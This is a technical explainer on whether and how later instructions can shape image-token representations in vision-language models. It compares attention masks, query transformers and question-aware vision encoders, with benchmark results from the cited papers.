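For Qwen3-VL-8B, then, damage to the image tokens is the least likely explanation, and distance alone is not enough to explain the results. The closed path, together with training that taught the model to rely on it, fits the results best. There is less evidence for the other models.

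### Several images in a dialogue

In a conversation, an image can come after one instruction and before another. Suppose a user sends a photo of a kitchen, asks "Is the oven on?", gets an answer, sends a second photo, and asks "What has changed?" The first photo's tokens can't depend on either question. The second photo's tokens can depend on the first photo, the first question and the model's answer, but not on the second question.

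The second photo's tokens can therefore already reflect how it differs from the first, while the first photo's tokens remain unchanged. For both photos' tokens to reflect the task, the user has to put the request to look for changes before both photos.

The model's own answers also make it harder to measure the effect of an instruction. If the first question changes from "Is the oven on?" to "Is the window open?", the model's answer will change too. The second photo's tokens can attend to both the question and the answer, so comparing the two runs measures their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the question, an experimenter has to insert the same answer in both runs.

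Tian et al. (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-Image Vision-Language Models*, reduce a model's sensitivity to the position of an image among several by combining causal and bidirectional attention between images. If a question comes between two images, the second image's tokens can attend to the question in one layer with this combined attention, and the first image's tokens can attend to the second image's tokens in the next. The first image's representations could therefore depend on the question from the second such layer onwards, even though its tokens never attend to the question directly.

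### Cropped images that return during reasoning

Some reasoning models can zoom in on part of an image before they answer. If the question is "What number is on the bus?", the model writes the coordinates of the region to crop. Software cuts that region out of the original image, the vision encoder processes it, and the new image tokens join the sequence after the reasoning so far.

The question can affect these new tokens in two ways. First, it influences the crop's coordinates, and therefore which pixels the encoder receives. Questions about the bus and about a shop sign will usually produce different crops, so their tokens already differ when they leave the encoder. Second, in the decoder, the crop's tokens can attend to the question, the original image and the reasoning, so even an identical crop can have different hidden states under different questions.

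If the photo came before the question and the decoder is causal, the original image tokens don't change in either case. The crop adds a second representation of part of the scene, and the answer can draw on both. "The model looked again" can reasonably describe the whole process, but it doesn't mean that the model revised its first representation of the photo.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by inserting the same crop and the same reasoning text after two different questions. The crop's tokens should then be identical when they leave the encoder and the connector, and any difference inside the decoder must come from the question. If the reasoning text also varies, the difference includes its effect too.

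A crop usually shows the bus at a higher resolution than the original photo, which can make the number legible whatever the question was, so better answers after cropping would not measure this effect. The closest comparison in the experiments above is the prompt that repeats the whole image, because the second copy has the same pixels as the first. But its gain of 0.024 on NaturalBench over the echoed question could come from the influence of the question, from a second pass over the image, or from both.

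## Attention masks that let image tokens read later text

A causal mask lets information flow between the image and the question in only one direction, from whichever comes first to the other. This limit comes from the mask, not from the decoder's layers or weights, so a developer can remove it by changing some mask entries from minus infinity to 0. Image tokens can then attend to a question that comes after them, while the question's tokens still attend to the image.

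A prompt with two image tokens, two question tokens and one answer token is enough to show how the masks differ. Each row of the grid below is a position that attention is updating, and each column is a position it might attend to, in the order image, image, question, question, answer. A 1 means that the mask allows the connection and a 0 that it blocks it. The causal mask is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

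The image-first proof depends on the six entries in the top right corner, where the two image rows meet the question and answer columns. As long as all six are 0, nothing after the image can affect the image tokens.

### Bidirectional attention within an image

Gemma 3 changes the mask only within an image:

$$M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le i \text{ or if } i \text{ and } j \text{ belong to the same image}, \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ otherwise}$$

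$$\begin{bmatrix} 1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The only new connection lets the first image token attend to the second. The corner is still all zeros, so the image tokens are the same for every later question. In the toy model from earlier sections, each layer adds to each value the mean of all the values it can see. After one layer, image tokens of 1 and 3 become 2 and 5 with the causal mask and 3 and 5 with this one, whether the question token is 5 or −1.

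*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies the 4-billion-parameter version, reports that Gemma 3 models use bidirectional attention over image tokens. Google's *Gemma explained*, which includes a script that draws the mask for a sample prompt, says that bidirectional attention suits input the model doesn't have to generate. Abhinandan and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B did equally well in both prompt orders. The mask prevents image tokens from attending to a later question, so that question's effect on the image tokens can't explain the result.

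Programs that run the same model may implement its attention mask differently. SGLang, a program for serving language models, processed Gemma 3's prompts with a purely causal mask, according to *Support bidirectional attention for Gemma-3* (zzhbrr, 2025), a code change that SGLang's developers adopted in February 2026. The same weights therefore produced different image tokens in different programs. The two-instruction experiment wouldn't reveal this difference, because both masks prevent image tokens from attending to the question and both would give a cosine of 1.000.

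The evidence is mixed on whether bidirectional attention among image tokens is an improvement over a causal mask, even though an image has no natural left-to-right order. In the training runs in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, the model stayed on a plateau for hundreds of steps before it learned to use the image more precisely. With the image inside the user's message, the model left the plateau at step 647 with a causal mask and at step 765 with bidirectional attention. With the image at the start of the sequence, bidirectional attention was faster, leaving the plateau at step 895 compared with step 1,230 for the causal mask.

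### The prefix mask

A prefix mask lets all prompt tokens attend to one another and keeps generated tokens causal. If $p$ is the last position of the prompt, the formula is

$$M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le \max(i, p), \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ otherwise}$$

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Four of the six corner entries are now 1, and the two that remain 0 hide the answer. The question can change the image tokens starting in the first decoder layer. In the toy model, the image tokens become 4 and 6 if the question token is 5, and 2 and 4 if it is −1. The question token still reads the whole image, so it becomes 8 or 0, respectively, as in the image-first causal prompt.

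*Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) credits the prefix mask to T5, an earlier text model. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) used it in *PaliGemma*, a multimodal model that connects a SigLIP vision encoder to the Gemma-2B decoder through a single linear layer. The image comes first and takes up 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, depending on its resolution. Beyer and colleagues chose the mask so that image tokens could "lookahead" at the task and update their representations. When a question concerns two pictures, the mask lets the first picture's tokens depend on the second picture.

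PaliGemma's decoder, Gemma-2B, was originally a causal language model. Beyer and colleagues then trained all of PaliGemma on a billion examples with the prefix mask, and the model performed well on nearly 40 tasks. A decoder trained with a causal mask can therefore learn to use a different one.

Beyer and colleagues also compared the prefix mask with two more restrictive ones, training on 100 million examples before fine-tuning for individual tasks. One used causal attention for the prompt's text but kept bidirectional attention within the image, as in Gemma 3, and the other used causal attention throughout. Both worked, but clearly less well than the prefix mask. They conclude that letting image tokens attend to the question helps.

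The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the prefix mask changes two things. It lets image tokens attend to the question, and it also lets early words of the question attend to later ones. In "Where in the picture is the plate?", for example, "Where" can attend to "plate". A third version, in which question tokens attend to each other in both directions but image tokens can't attend to the question, would show how much of the gain comes from each change.

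Earlier access to the task doesn't always help. One of PaliGemma's benchmarks asks for a description of a particular screen element, such as a button. Beyer and colleagues identified the element either by coordinates in the prompt, which can affect the image tokens from decoder layer 1, or by a red box drawn on the picture, which already changes the vision encoder's output. The model scored 135.3 with coordinates and 136.0 with the box, a difference well within the variation between runs.

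Some robot-control software still builds on PaliGemma. For example, OpenTau includes code for a version of the robot policy π0.5 that uses a PaliGemma model with 18 decoder layers and 256 image tokens. But a system built from PaliGemma's weights can use a different attention mask, so identifying its mask requires checking the attention code as well as the model's name.

### Modality-mutual attention

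In a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, Wang and colleagues let image tokens attend to the question but left the rest of the causal mask unchanged. For $m$ image tokens followed by $n$ question tokens, their mask is

$$M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le i \text{ or if } i \le m < j \le m+n, \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ otherwise}$$

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1&0&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

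They call this modality-mutual attention. The first image token still can't attend to the second, but from layer 2 on it can receive information about the second through the question. The question tokens attend to the whole image in layer 1, and the first image token attends to them in layer 2. In the toy model with a question token of 5, the first image token goes from 1 to 4 and then to 10. If the second image token had started as 6 instead of 3, the first would still be 4 after one layer but 10.5 after two.

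This indirect route is also why Wang and colleagues used the mask only in fine-tuning. During pretraining, the model learns to write captions one word at a time. If image tokens could attend to the caption, the model could score well by copying. The first layer could copy the caption's second word into an image token, and the second layer could pass it to the first word's position, where the model has to predict it. In fine-tuning, the image tokens can attend to the question but not to the answer the model has to produce.

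The main experiments used three language models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, with 144 image tokens per picture and the same training data for every method. Wang and colleagues compared their mask with four alternatives:

- an ordinary causal mask;
- dual-order training, the method described earlier that uses text-first prompts before image-first ones;
- concentric causal attention, which changes the positions and mask of the image tokens to favour the centre of the picture;
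- mixed attention, which is bidirectional within the image and causal elsewhere.

These are some of the results for Phi-3.5-Mini. MMBench covers general visual understanding, POPE asks whether objects are present, the 2D part of CV-Bench tests counting and spatial relations, and RealWorldQA tests spatial understanding in photos:

| Method | Can the question change image tokens at test time? | MMBench | POPE | CV-Bench 2D | RealWorldQA |
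|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | No | 64.9 | 79.8 | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| Dual-order training | No | 43.8 | 82.7 | 52.2 | 50.5 |
| Concentric causal attention | No | 67.4 | 81.9 | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Mixed attention | No | 68.3 | 82.2 | 54.4 | 51.5 |
| Modality-mutual attention | Yes | 71.8 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 52.3 |

Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.2% on 12 benchmarks across the three models, measured against the better of concentric and mixed attention on each benchmark. The gain over the causal mask is larger. On newer models, they compared their method only with the causal mask, and Qwen3-8B's average on the vision-centred benchmarks rose from 64.3 to 68.0.

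Much of the improvement over the causal mask doesn't require image tokens to read the question. On the four benchmarks in the table, mixed attention achieved roughly half to four-fifths of that improvement, although its image-token representations are the same for every question.

Dual-order training matched modality-mutual attention on POPE but scored far below the causal baseline on MMBench. Doubling the number of fine-tuning steps raised MMBench to only 54.0, while POPE rose to 84.4, higher than with modality-mutual attention. The extra training makes this comparison unequal, but the finished model's image tokens don't depend on the question, so better weights alone can produce POPE gains of this size.

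Wang and colleagues also measured how much attention image tokens pay to different kinds of words. On POPE, the average was 0.24 for nouns and 0.23 for words about relations and positions. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, it peaked at 0.08. They interpret this to mean that the model uses the question selectively, when a task requires careful checking against the image.

Modality-mutual attention improved scores more on MMMU, where image tokens attended least to the question, than on POPE, where they attended most. Its relative gains over the better rival were 12% to 28% on MMMU and 0.6% to 2.5% on POPE, possibly because POPE scores had less room to rise. The MMMU comparison may also be unreliable, because the methods may not all have answered the same questions. In the breakdown by subject for Phi-3.5-Mini, every score for the causal and modality-mutual masks is a multiple of 20,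 which suggests about five questions per subject, while the scores for concentric causal attention fit 30.

In one example, Wang and colleagues matched image tokens to objects in a photo of a meal and found that those tokens mainly attended to the word "where" in the question. The match is approximate because the connector they used lets each image token include features from anywhere in the picture. High attention also doesn't show how much the image tokens changed, which would require comparing their hidden states under two questions.

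Another test let image tokens attend to 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the text. Performance on three benchmarks rose steadily with access. This fits the idea that the question's content helps, but more access also adds indirect routes between image tokens.

### Changing the mask without retraining

At ICLR 2026, Pei and colleagues changed the attention masks of trained LLaVA models without retraining them. Their future-aware masks let image tokens attend to later image tokens, later text, or both, while text tokens remain causal. For a single image followed by a question, the mask that adds only later image tokens matches Gemma 3's, and the one that adds only later text matches modality-mutual attention. With several images, the image-only mask also lets tokens in one image attend to tokens in later images.

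On ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks, Pei and colleagues found that letting image tokens attend to later tokens raised a text-overlap score from 15.29 to 15.55. Letting text tokens attend to later text tokens lowered the score to 0.11. A causally trained model can thus still work without retraining when some connections from image tokens are added, but not when connections between text tokens are added.

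They conclude that the best mask depends on the task. In their account, access to both later image tokens and later text helps with sequences of images, access to later image tokens helps with comparing pictures, and access to later text helps with questions about text in images. For example, access to both raised the visual navigation score from 31 to 32, and access to later image tokens raised the score on a test of describing visual relations from 16.6 to 18.1. The biggest gain was on TextVQA, where access to later text raised the score from 32.0 to 38.5.

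The full results don't support this explanation for TextVQA:

| Model and benchmark | Causal mask | Later image tokens | Later text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, TextVQA | 32.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA 13B, TextVQA | 49.5 | 52.5 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA 7B, OCR-VQA | 22.5 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| LLaVA 13B, OCR-VQA | 45.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| LLaVA 7B, state change | 30.0 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
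| LLaVA 13B, state change | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 37.0 |

Access to later image tokens alone raised TextVQA scores as much as access to later text in the 7-billion-parameter model, and more in the 13-billion-parameter model. On OCR-VQA, which also involves reading text in images, the larger model lost four points under each of the three masks. Many of the other differences are small. The accuracy scores move in half-point steps, which is consistent with about 200 questions per benchmark, so a one-point gain may be only two more correct answers.

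Pei and colleagues also propose a lightweight version that keeps the causal mask but changes the attention scores. For each image token $i$, it calculates scores for the later positions that the chosen future-aware mask would open. It slides a small window over these scores, takes the highest score in each window and adds these maxima together. The total, $c_i$, goes into the image token's score for the first position in the sequence:

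$$s'_{i1} = s_{i1} + c_i$$

Suppose an image token has scores of 1 and 0 for the first two positions, so its attention weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If $c_i$ is 1, the scores become 2 and 0, and the weights become about 0.88 and 0.12. The image token takes more from the first position and less from the second, but receives no values from later positions.

If the later positions include the question, its wording can change $c_i$, and therefore the image tokens, starting at the first decoder layer. The question affects only how much weight each image token gives to the first position. A researcher who checked only the mask would see the ordinary causal triangle and wrongly conclude that the image-first proof applies.

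This lightweight version scored 37.5 on TextVQA with access to later text, compared with 38.5 for the corresponding mask. Since it passes no values from the question directly to the image tokens, most of the gain doesn't depend on copying the question's content into them. The gain may come simply from a change in how the image tokens distribute attention. The lightweight versions took about 26 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 43 to 83 for the masks.

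### Encoder-decoder language models

An encoder-decoder language model processes its input in one stack of layers, the language encoder, and generates the answer in another, the decoder. The language encoder is separate from the vision encoder and usually has no causal mask. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* describes a current example, T5Gemma 2, which uses the same SigLIP vision encoder as Gemma 3. As in Gemma 3, the image becomes 256 tokens, but they enter a bidirectional language encoder instead of the decoder.

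If the language encoder's input also includes the question, the question can change the image tokens from that encoder's first layer. In the version with about a billion parameters in each stack, the language encoder and decoder each have 26 layers. Every decoder layer calculates its own keys and values from the language encoder's final output, so the image tokens stop changing before the decoder generates the first word of the answer.

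A researcher comparing the image tokens under two questions has to record them in the language encoder, because the decoder has no hidden states at image positions, only the keys and values it computes from the language encoder's output.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of placeholders for its answer and fills them in over several steps, often more than one at a time, rather than from left to right. Standard versions have no attention mask, so every entry in the grid is 1, including the two that connect the image tokens to the answer. The image tokens' representations can therefore change at every step as the answer is filled in, even though the picture and question stay the same.

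In the toy model, suppose the question has the value 5 and the answer is a single placeholder with the value 0. The mean of 1, 3, 5 and 0 is 2.25, so the image tokens become 3.25 and 5.25. If the model then replaces the placeholder with a word whose value is 4, the mean rises to 3.25 and the image tokens become 4.25 and 6.25 at the next step.

*LaViDa* (2025), a multimodal diffusion model, uses full attention in its standard training but a prefix mask when it generates answers. Under this mask, image and question tokens can attend to one another but not to the answer, so the toy image tokens would stay at 4 and 6. The model can therefore store their keys and values and reuse them at each step, which saves a lot of computation when each image has more than 900 tokens.

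In a diffusion model with full attention, both the instruction and the partly written answer can affect the image tokens. If two runs with different instructions start with the same number of identical answer placeholders, any difference between their image tokens at the first step, beyond rounding error, must come from the instructions. After that step, the partly written answers will usually differ too, so they can also contribute to the difference.

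### The cost of recomputing the image

When the image tokens depend on the question, a model can reuse the output of the vision encoder and connector for the next question, but it has to process the image again in the language model's layers. At its highest resolution, PaliGemma has to run 4,096 image tokens through the decoder again for each new question.

Suppose a user asks about the cat in a photo and then about the television. The software can add the second question to the prompt and recompute everything, so that the image tokens can depend on both questions. It can instead reuse the stored image tokens, which takes less computation but leaves them adapted to the question about the cat. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in training by splitting dialogues into single exchanges.

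Letting $m$ image tokens attend to $n$ question tokens also adds $mn$ allowed connections to the $L(L+1)/2$ in a causal mask over $L$ prompt tokens. For Wang and colleagues' 144 image tokens and a 30-token question, this adds 4,320 connections to the original 15,225. They say that their mask adds no computation, which is true of software that calculates every attention score before blocking some of them, but software that skips blocked connections would have to calculate more scores.

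### Better image tokens or more computation

Better answers with a prefix mask don't show that the image tokens represent the picture more accurately. The model might just be using the image positions for extra computation on the question. Beyer and colleagues say that the mask lets more tokens take part in the "thinking" from the start.

Another experiment with PaliGemma shows how to separate two such causes. Raising the image resolution from 224 to 448 pixels a side improved many scores, but it gave the model both more detail and four times as many image tokens. To add tokens without adding detail, Beyer and colleagues shrank pictures to 224 pixels and then enlarged them to 448. On the tasks that benefited from higher resolution, these resized pictures produced about half the gain.

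A similar control for the masks would train two models. In the first, image tokens would attend to the real question. In the second, they would instead attend to an unrelated question of the same length. The real question and the answer could not attend to the unrelated question, but its tokens would still attend to the image, so they could pass information between parts of the image as the real question's tokens do. If both models improved equally over one with a causal mask, the content of the question would not be the cause of the improvement.

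An experimenter could also test a trained model without further training, by running it on a picture with one question, storing the image tokens' keys and values, and using them to answer another question about the same picture. If accuracy stayed the same, the model wouldn't need image tokens adapted to the question it was answering. If accuracy fell, the cause might be misleading information from the first question, so the experimenter should also try image tokens computed with a neutral instruction such as "describe the image".

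Even a drop in both cases wouldn't prove that the right question makes the image tokens represent the picture better. The tokens might just carry a copy of the question that the model has learned to rely on. A test of the representation itself would use the image tokens for a visual task without asking the model for an answer, as Liu, Kamath and colleagues did with street scenes and matching points. It would compare image tokens produced under a relevant question, an irrelevant one and no question, with the same weights and mask.

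## Query transformers and vision encoders that receive the instruction

A developer can leave a causal, image-first decoder unchanged and give the instruction to the connector or the vision encoder instead. The decoder then receives different image tokens for "What sport is on TV?" and "What is the cat doing?", although no image token can attend to the question inside the decoder. This breaks the image-first proof's assumption that the encoder and connector receive no text. The rest of the proof still holds, so the decoder is still limited in what it can do with those differences.

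### Inside a query transformer

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the query transformer, or Q-Former, to connect a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model, where "frozen" means that training doesn't change the weights. A simple connector turns each patch feature, or each small block of them, into one image token. The Q-Former instead has 32 learned vectors of 768 numbers each, called queries, which collect information from the patch features and become the image tokens. (These are whole token positions, unlike the queries that each position computes during attention.) The learned queries are part of the model's weights, so they start out the same for every picture. One of the encoders used in *BLIP-2* produces 257 features of 1,024 numbers each, which the Q-Former compresses to less than a tenth of their total size.

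The Q-Former starts from the weights of BERT-base, a 12-layer text model, and adds a cross-attention step to every other layer. In self-attention, the positions in a sequence attend to one another, while in cross-attention they attend to vectors outside the sequence, here the encoder's patch features.

BLIP-2's Q-Former normally receives only the image. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, also gave it the instruction. Let $Q^{k}$ be the queries after layer $k$, $T^{k}$ the instruction tokens after that layer, and $V$ the patch features. Leaving out normalisation, a layer with cross-attention computes

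$$\tilde{Q}^{k} = Q^{k-1} + \big[\mathrm{SelfAttn}^{k}([\,Q^{k-1};\,T^{k-1}\,])\big]_{\text{queries}}$$

$$\hat{Q}^{k} = \tilde{Q}^{k} + \mathrm{CrossAttn}^{k}(\tilde{Q}^{k}, V)$$

$$Q^{k} = \hat{Q}^{k} + \mathrm{FFN}^{k}(\hat{Q}^{k})$$

In words:

1. The queries and the instruction tokens attend to one another, and each query adds what it has read to its own vector.
2. The queries attend to the patch features. The instruction tokens skip this step, so they can get visual information only from the queries, in the self-attention of later layers.
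3. A feed-forward network processes each position separately.

Layers without cross-attention skip the middle step. After layer 12, the model discards the instruction tokens and projects the queries to the width of the language model:

$$Z = Q^{12}W + b$$

The decoder receives these 32 vectors as its image tokens. The instruction also goes to the language model as ordinary text, so it enters the overall architecture in two places.

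The vision encoder receives only pixels, so the patch features $V$ are the same for every instruction. The cross-attention step is therefore selective reading, as when a question token attends to fixed image representations in an image-first decoder. Here, however, the query vectors that attend to $V$ then become the decoder's image tokens.

When BLIP-2 answers questions without further training, its Q-Former receives no text, and the prompt comes after the 32 image tokens. With a causal decoder, the tokens for a given image are therefore the same for every question. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2 for visual question answering, they also gave the question to the Q-Former, to guide its cross-attention towards informative regions. InstructBLIP extended this from a single task to instructions in general. Knowing that a model is BLIP-2, or that it uses a Q-Former, is thus not enough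 to tell whether its image tokens can depend on the instruction.

### Queries can carry the words of the instruction

In the first layer, self-attention comes before cross-attention, so different instructions produce different queries before cross-attention adds any information about the image.

The difference that the instruction creates between queries can remain in the output even when both queries receive the same information from the image. For example, suppose a Q-Former has one query, which starts at 0, and self-attention adds the mean of the query and the instruction token. The instruction token is 5 for the question about sport and −1 for the question about the cat, so the query becomes 2.5 or −0.5. The patch features are 1 and 3. If cross-attention weights them equally under both questions, it adds 2 each time. The outputs are then 4.5 and 1.5, which still differ by 3.

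Suppose the question about sport makes the query read only the patch with the value 3, and the question about the cat makes it read only the patch with the value 1. The outputs are 5.5 and 0.5. The gap grows to 5, of which 2 comes from reading different parts of the image and 3 from the instruction itself. In a real Q-Former, later layers mix these two contributions, so they can't be separated by subtraction.

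Li and colleagues guarded against this kind of copying when they trained BLIP-2. In one training task, the Q-Former matches pictures with their captions. If the queries could attend to the caption, they could copy it instead of using the picture, so a mask blocks attention between queries and text to prevent an "information leak". In another task, the model has to classify whether a picture and caption belong together, and there the queries and text can attend to each other freely. InstructBLIP starts from these weights, so its queries were trained to combine text with image features before instruction training begins.

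A difference between the queries under two instructions doesn't show that they contain different visual information, because the queries may have copied text from the instructions. Ruling this out requires controls, such as running the same instructions on a blank image.

Some instructions contain visual information. For datasets about text in pictures, Dai and colleagues added to the instruction the words that character-recognition software had found in the image. An experiment that compares two instructions has to keep this added text the same in both runs.

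### InstructBLIP's ablation

InstructBLIP beat BLIP-2 by a wide margin, but it also had much more varied training, on 13 datasets rewritten as instructions. To isolate the instruction's effect on the Q-Former, Dai and colleagues trained a version in which only the language model received the instruction. They did this with two frozen language models, Flan-T5-XL and Vicuna-7B. None of the five benchmarks below was part of the training data:

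| Benchmark | Flan-T5-XL: BLIP-2 | Instruction to language model only | Instruction to Q-Former too | Vicuna-7B: BLIP-2 | Instruction to language model only | Instruction to Q-Former too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 44.0 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| ScienceQA, questions with images | 54.9 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
| IconQA | 45.5 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 39.7 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
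| VizWiz | 29.8 | 25.1 | 32.7 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 34.5 |
| iVQA, questions about videos | 40.4 | 47.5 | 53.1 | 27.5 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

Giving the instruction to the Q-Former improved scores in all ten comparisons, by 1.0 to 15.4 points. On four datasets used in training, it raised the average from 89.8 to 94.1 with Flan-T5-XL and from 98.9 to 100.8 with Vicuna-7B (averages can exceed 100 because they include captioning scores). Dai and colleagues attribute the larger gains to tasks that need spatial or temporal reasoning, where the instruction can direct the queries to informative regions.

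Comparing the two language models partly tests that account. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, so its image tokens can attend to the question even if the Q-Former doesn't receive it. Vicuna is a causal decoder, so when the image comes first, its image tokens can depend on the question only through the Q-Former. If this dependence were the whole benefit, giving the Q-Former the question should help Vicuna more. It did on iVQA, but the gain was larger for Flan-T5 on the other four benchmarks.

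The queries might also help by passing on the task in a form that a frozen language model follows more easily, such as a signal to give a one-word answer. The ablation can't distinguish this from better visual selection, because either effect would raise the scores.

These results date from 2023, and the set-up made instruction-awareness unusually important. Dai and colleagues trained only the Q-Former on instructions, and it had to fit everything the language model might need from the image into a few dozen vectors. A model that passes thousands of image tokens to a trainable decoder has less need to select visual information in advance.

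### Query transformers in 2025 and 2026

Most leading open models take the second approach. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that models such as InternVL3 cut an image into tiles and pass on a varying number of image tokens, and that this design overtook connectors with a fixed number of queries. The Q-Former is still used, often without the instruction. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) lists it as a standard connector, along with linear projections and small feed-forward networks, and defines all of them as functions of the image features alone. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) likewise presents the BLIP-2 version, with 32 or 64 queries, as a template for linking frozen models.

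The instruction-aware version survives in more specialised systems. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Adapt*, use it to judge image quality, where one instruction might ask whether a photo is blurred and another might ask for an overall assessment. They argue that a small number of queries loses fine visual detail, so they don't send the queries to the decoder. Each patch feature reads from the Q-Former's output by cross-attention, and a gate mixes the result with the original feature:

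$$\tilde{F} = \mathrm{CrossAttn}(F_v, F_{vt}), \qquad F = (1-g)\,\tilde{F} + g\,F_v$$

Here $F_v$ stands for the patch features, $F_{vt}$ for the Q-Former's output, and $g$ for the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The decoder receives a full set of patches, each of which can depend on the instruction. The encoder's own output is still the same for every instruction, so any difference would first appear one step later.

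In robotics, *Action QFormer* (Ji, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar module after a multimodal model instead of before its decoder. The queries first read the hidden states of a navigation instruction, then those of the camera image, and a separate network turns the result into a path. In tests that moved from simulation to real rooms without further training, task success rose from 18.8% to 56.3%. The baseline also mixed image and instruction, through ordinary self-attention, so access to the instruction doesn't by itself explain the gain. Ji and colleagues attribute it largely to training, during which the queries absorb part of the weight updates that would otherwise disrupt the multimodal model. When the robot is running, the module changes what the path network receives but not the image tokens inside the multimodal model.

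### Question-aware vision transformers

A Q-Former can only select from what the vision encoder has kept, so if the encoder's features no longer contain the small print on a sign, no instruction to the Q-Former can recover it. To address this, *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning* (Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues, 2024) introduces QA-ViT, which passes the question to the vision encoder itself.

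QA-ViT first converts the question into vectors, using the text encoder of the language model or, in a decoder-only model, its table of word vectors. A small network for each fused encoder layer $i$ then maps these vectors into the space of that layer's patch features:

$$F_Q^{\,i} = \mathrm{MLP}^{i}(\mathcal{E}(q))$$

The fused layer appends the question vectors to the patch features $F_V$ and applies its existing, frozen self-attention to the combined sequence. It keeps only the outputs at the patch positions:

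$$F' = \big[\mathrm{Attention}([\,F_V;\,F_Q\,])\big]_{\text{patches}}, \qquad F_{VQ} = P(F') + \tanh(\beta)\,P_g(F')$$

$P$ is the layer's original output projection, $P_g$ is a new one, and $\beta$ is a learned number that starts at zero, so the new projection has no effect at first and is introduced gradually. Even when $\beta$ is zero, the first term can differ between questions because $F'$ already includes attention to the question vectors.

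Ganz and colleagues fuse the question only into the upper layers of the vision encoder. If these were the last 12 of 24 layers, an image's patch features would be the same for every question through layer 12 and could differ from layer 13 on. After that, the effect can also spread between patches, because they attend to each other in both directions.

They added QA-ViT to several models and trained each one with and without it. VQAv2 has general questions about photos, and TextVQA has questions about text in photos:

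| Model | VQAv2 without | VQAv2 with QA-ViT | TextVQA without | TextVQA with QA-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder with Flan-T5-base | 66.5 | 71.7 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| CLIP encoder with Flan-T5-large | 70.0 | 72.0 | 44.7 | 48.7 |
| CLIP encoder with Flan-T5-XL | 72.7 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 50.3 |
| BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XXL | 74.8 | 75.6 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| InstructBLIP with Flan-T5-XXL | 76.1 | 76.5 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
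| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 79.7 | 80.5 | 57.4 | 59.1 |

The gains shrink as the language model grows, but they shrink less on TextVQA. Ganz and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a larger language model can make up for misreading a feature but not for a detail missing from the encoder's output. InstructBLIP also gains slightly, even though its Q-Former already receives the instruction. This fits their view that the Q-Former acts too late to recover such details. On VizWiz, which was not in the training data, InstructBLIP's scores fell slightly.

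LLaVA-1.5 is the only model in the table with a causal decoder, so it is the only one that needs QA-ViT for its image-token representations to depend on an instruction that comes after the image. QA-ViT improved its scores by 0.8 points on VQAv2, 1.7 on TextVQA and 2.6 on VizWiz.

QA-ViT also adds trainable weights, which could improve the scores by themselves. Ganz and colleagues tested this in the Flan-T5-large version by giving the encoder the same fixed text for every question. The VQAv2 score rose by 0.1 points, compared with 2.0 when the encoder received the real question, and the TextVQA score rose by 1.1, compared with 4.0. Most of the improvement therefore depends on which text the encoder receives.

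The captioning results complicate this, because the gains can't come from adapting to a particular question. The Flan-T5-base model's score rose from 110.0 to 114.9 on COCO captions and from 86.3 to 96.1 on TextCaps, which requires reading text in the picture. For every image, the encoder received a generic phrase such as "Please provide a short depiction of the picture", although this does indicate that the task is captioning.

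The choice of layers affected scores more than the choice of text encoder. Fusing the question into the lower layers cut the Flan-T5-large model's scores to 67.9 and 41.7, below those of the version without QA-ViT. Ganz and colleagues suggest that lower layers extract basic visual details, which the question should not disturb. Replacing the language model's own text encoder with BERT or CLIP lowered scores by less than a point.

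Patch features can also carry the question's wording. When a patch attends to the question vectors, it adds their values to its own, as a query does in InstructBLIP. The fixed-text control shows that the question's content helps, but not that the patches then represent the picture better. According to Ganz and colleagues, an earlier model, pix2struct, draws the question as a header at the top of the image, so the pixels contain the words.

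### Scaling features according to the instruction

An older method doesn't involve attending to text at all. In feature-wise modulation, which Perez and colleagues proposed in 2018 under the name FiLM, the text determines a scale and a shift for each entry of the visual features:

$$x_i' = s(q) \odot x_i + b(q)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of the feature $x_i$ is multiplied by the matching entry of $s(q)$. The scale and shift are the same at every position in the image, so the text can strengthen a type of feature everywhere, but it can pick out a location only through the features already there.

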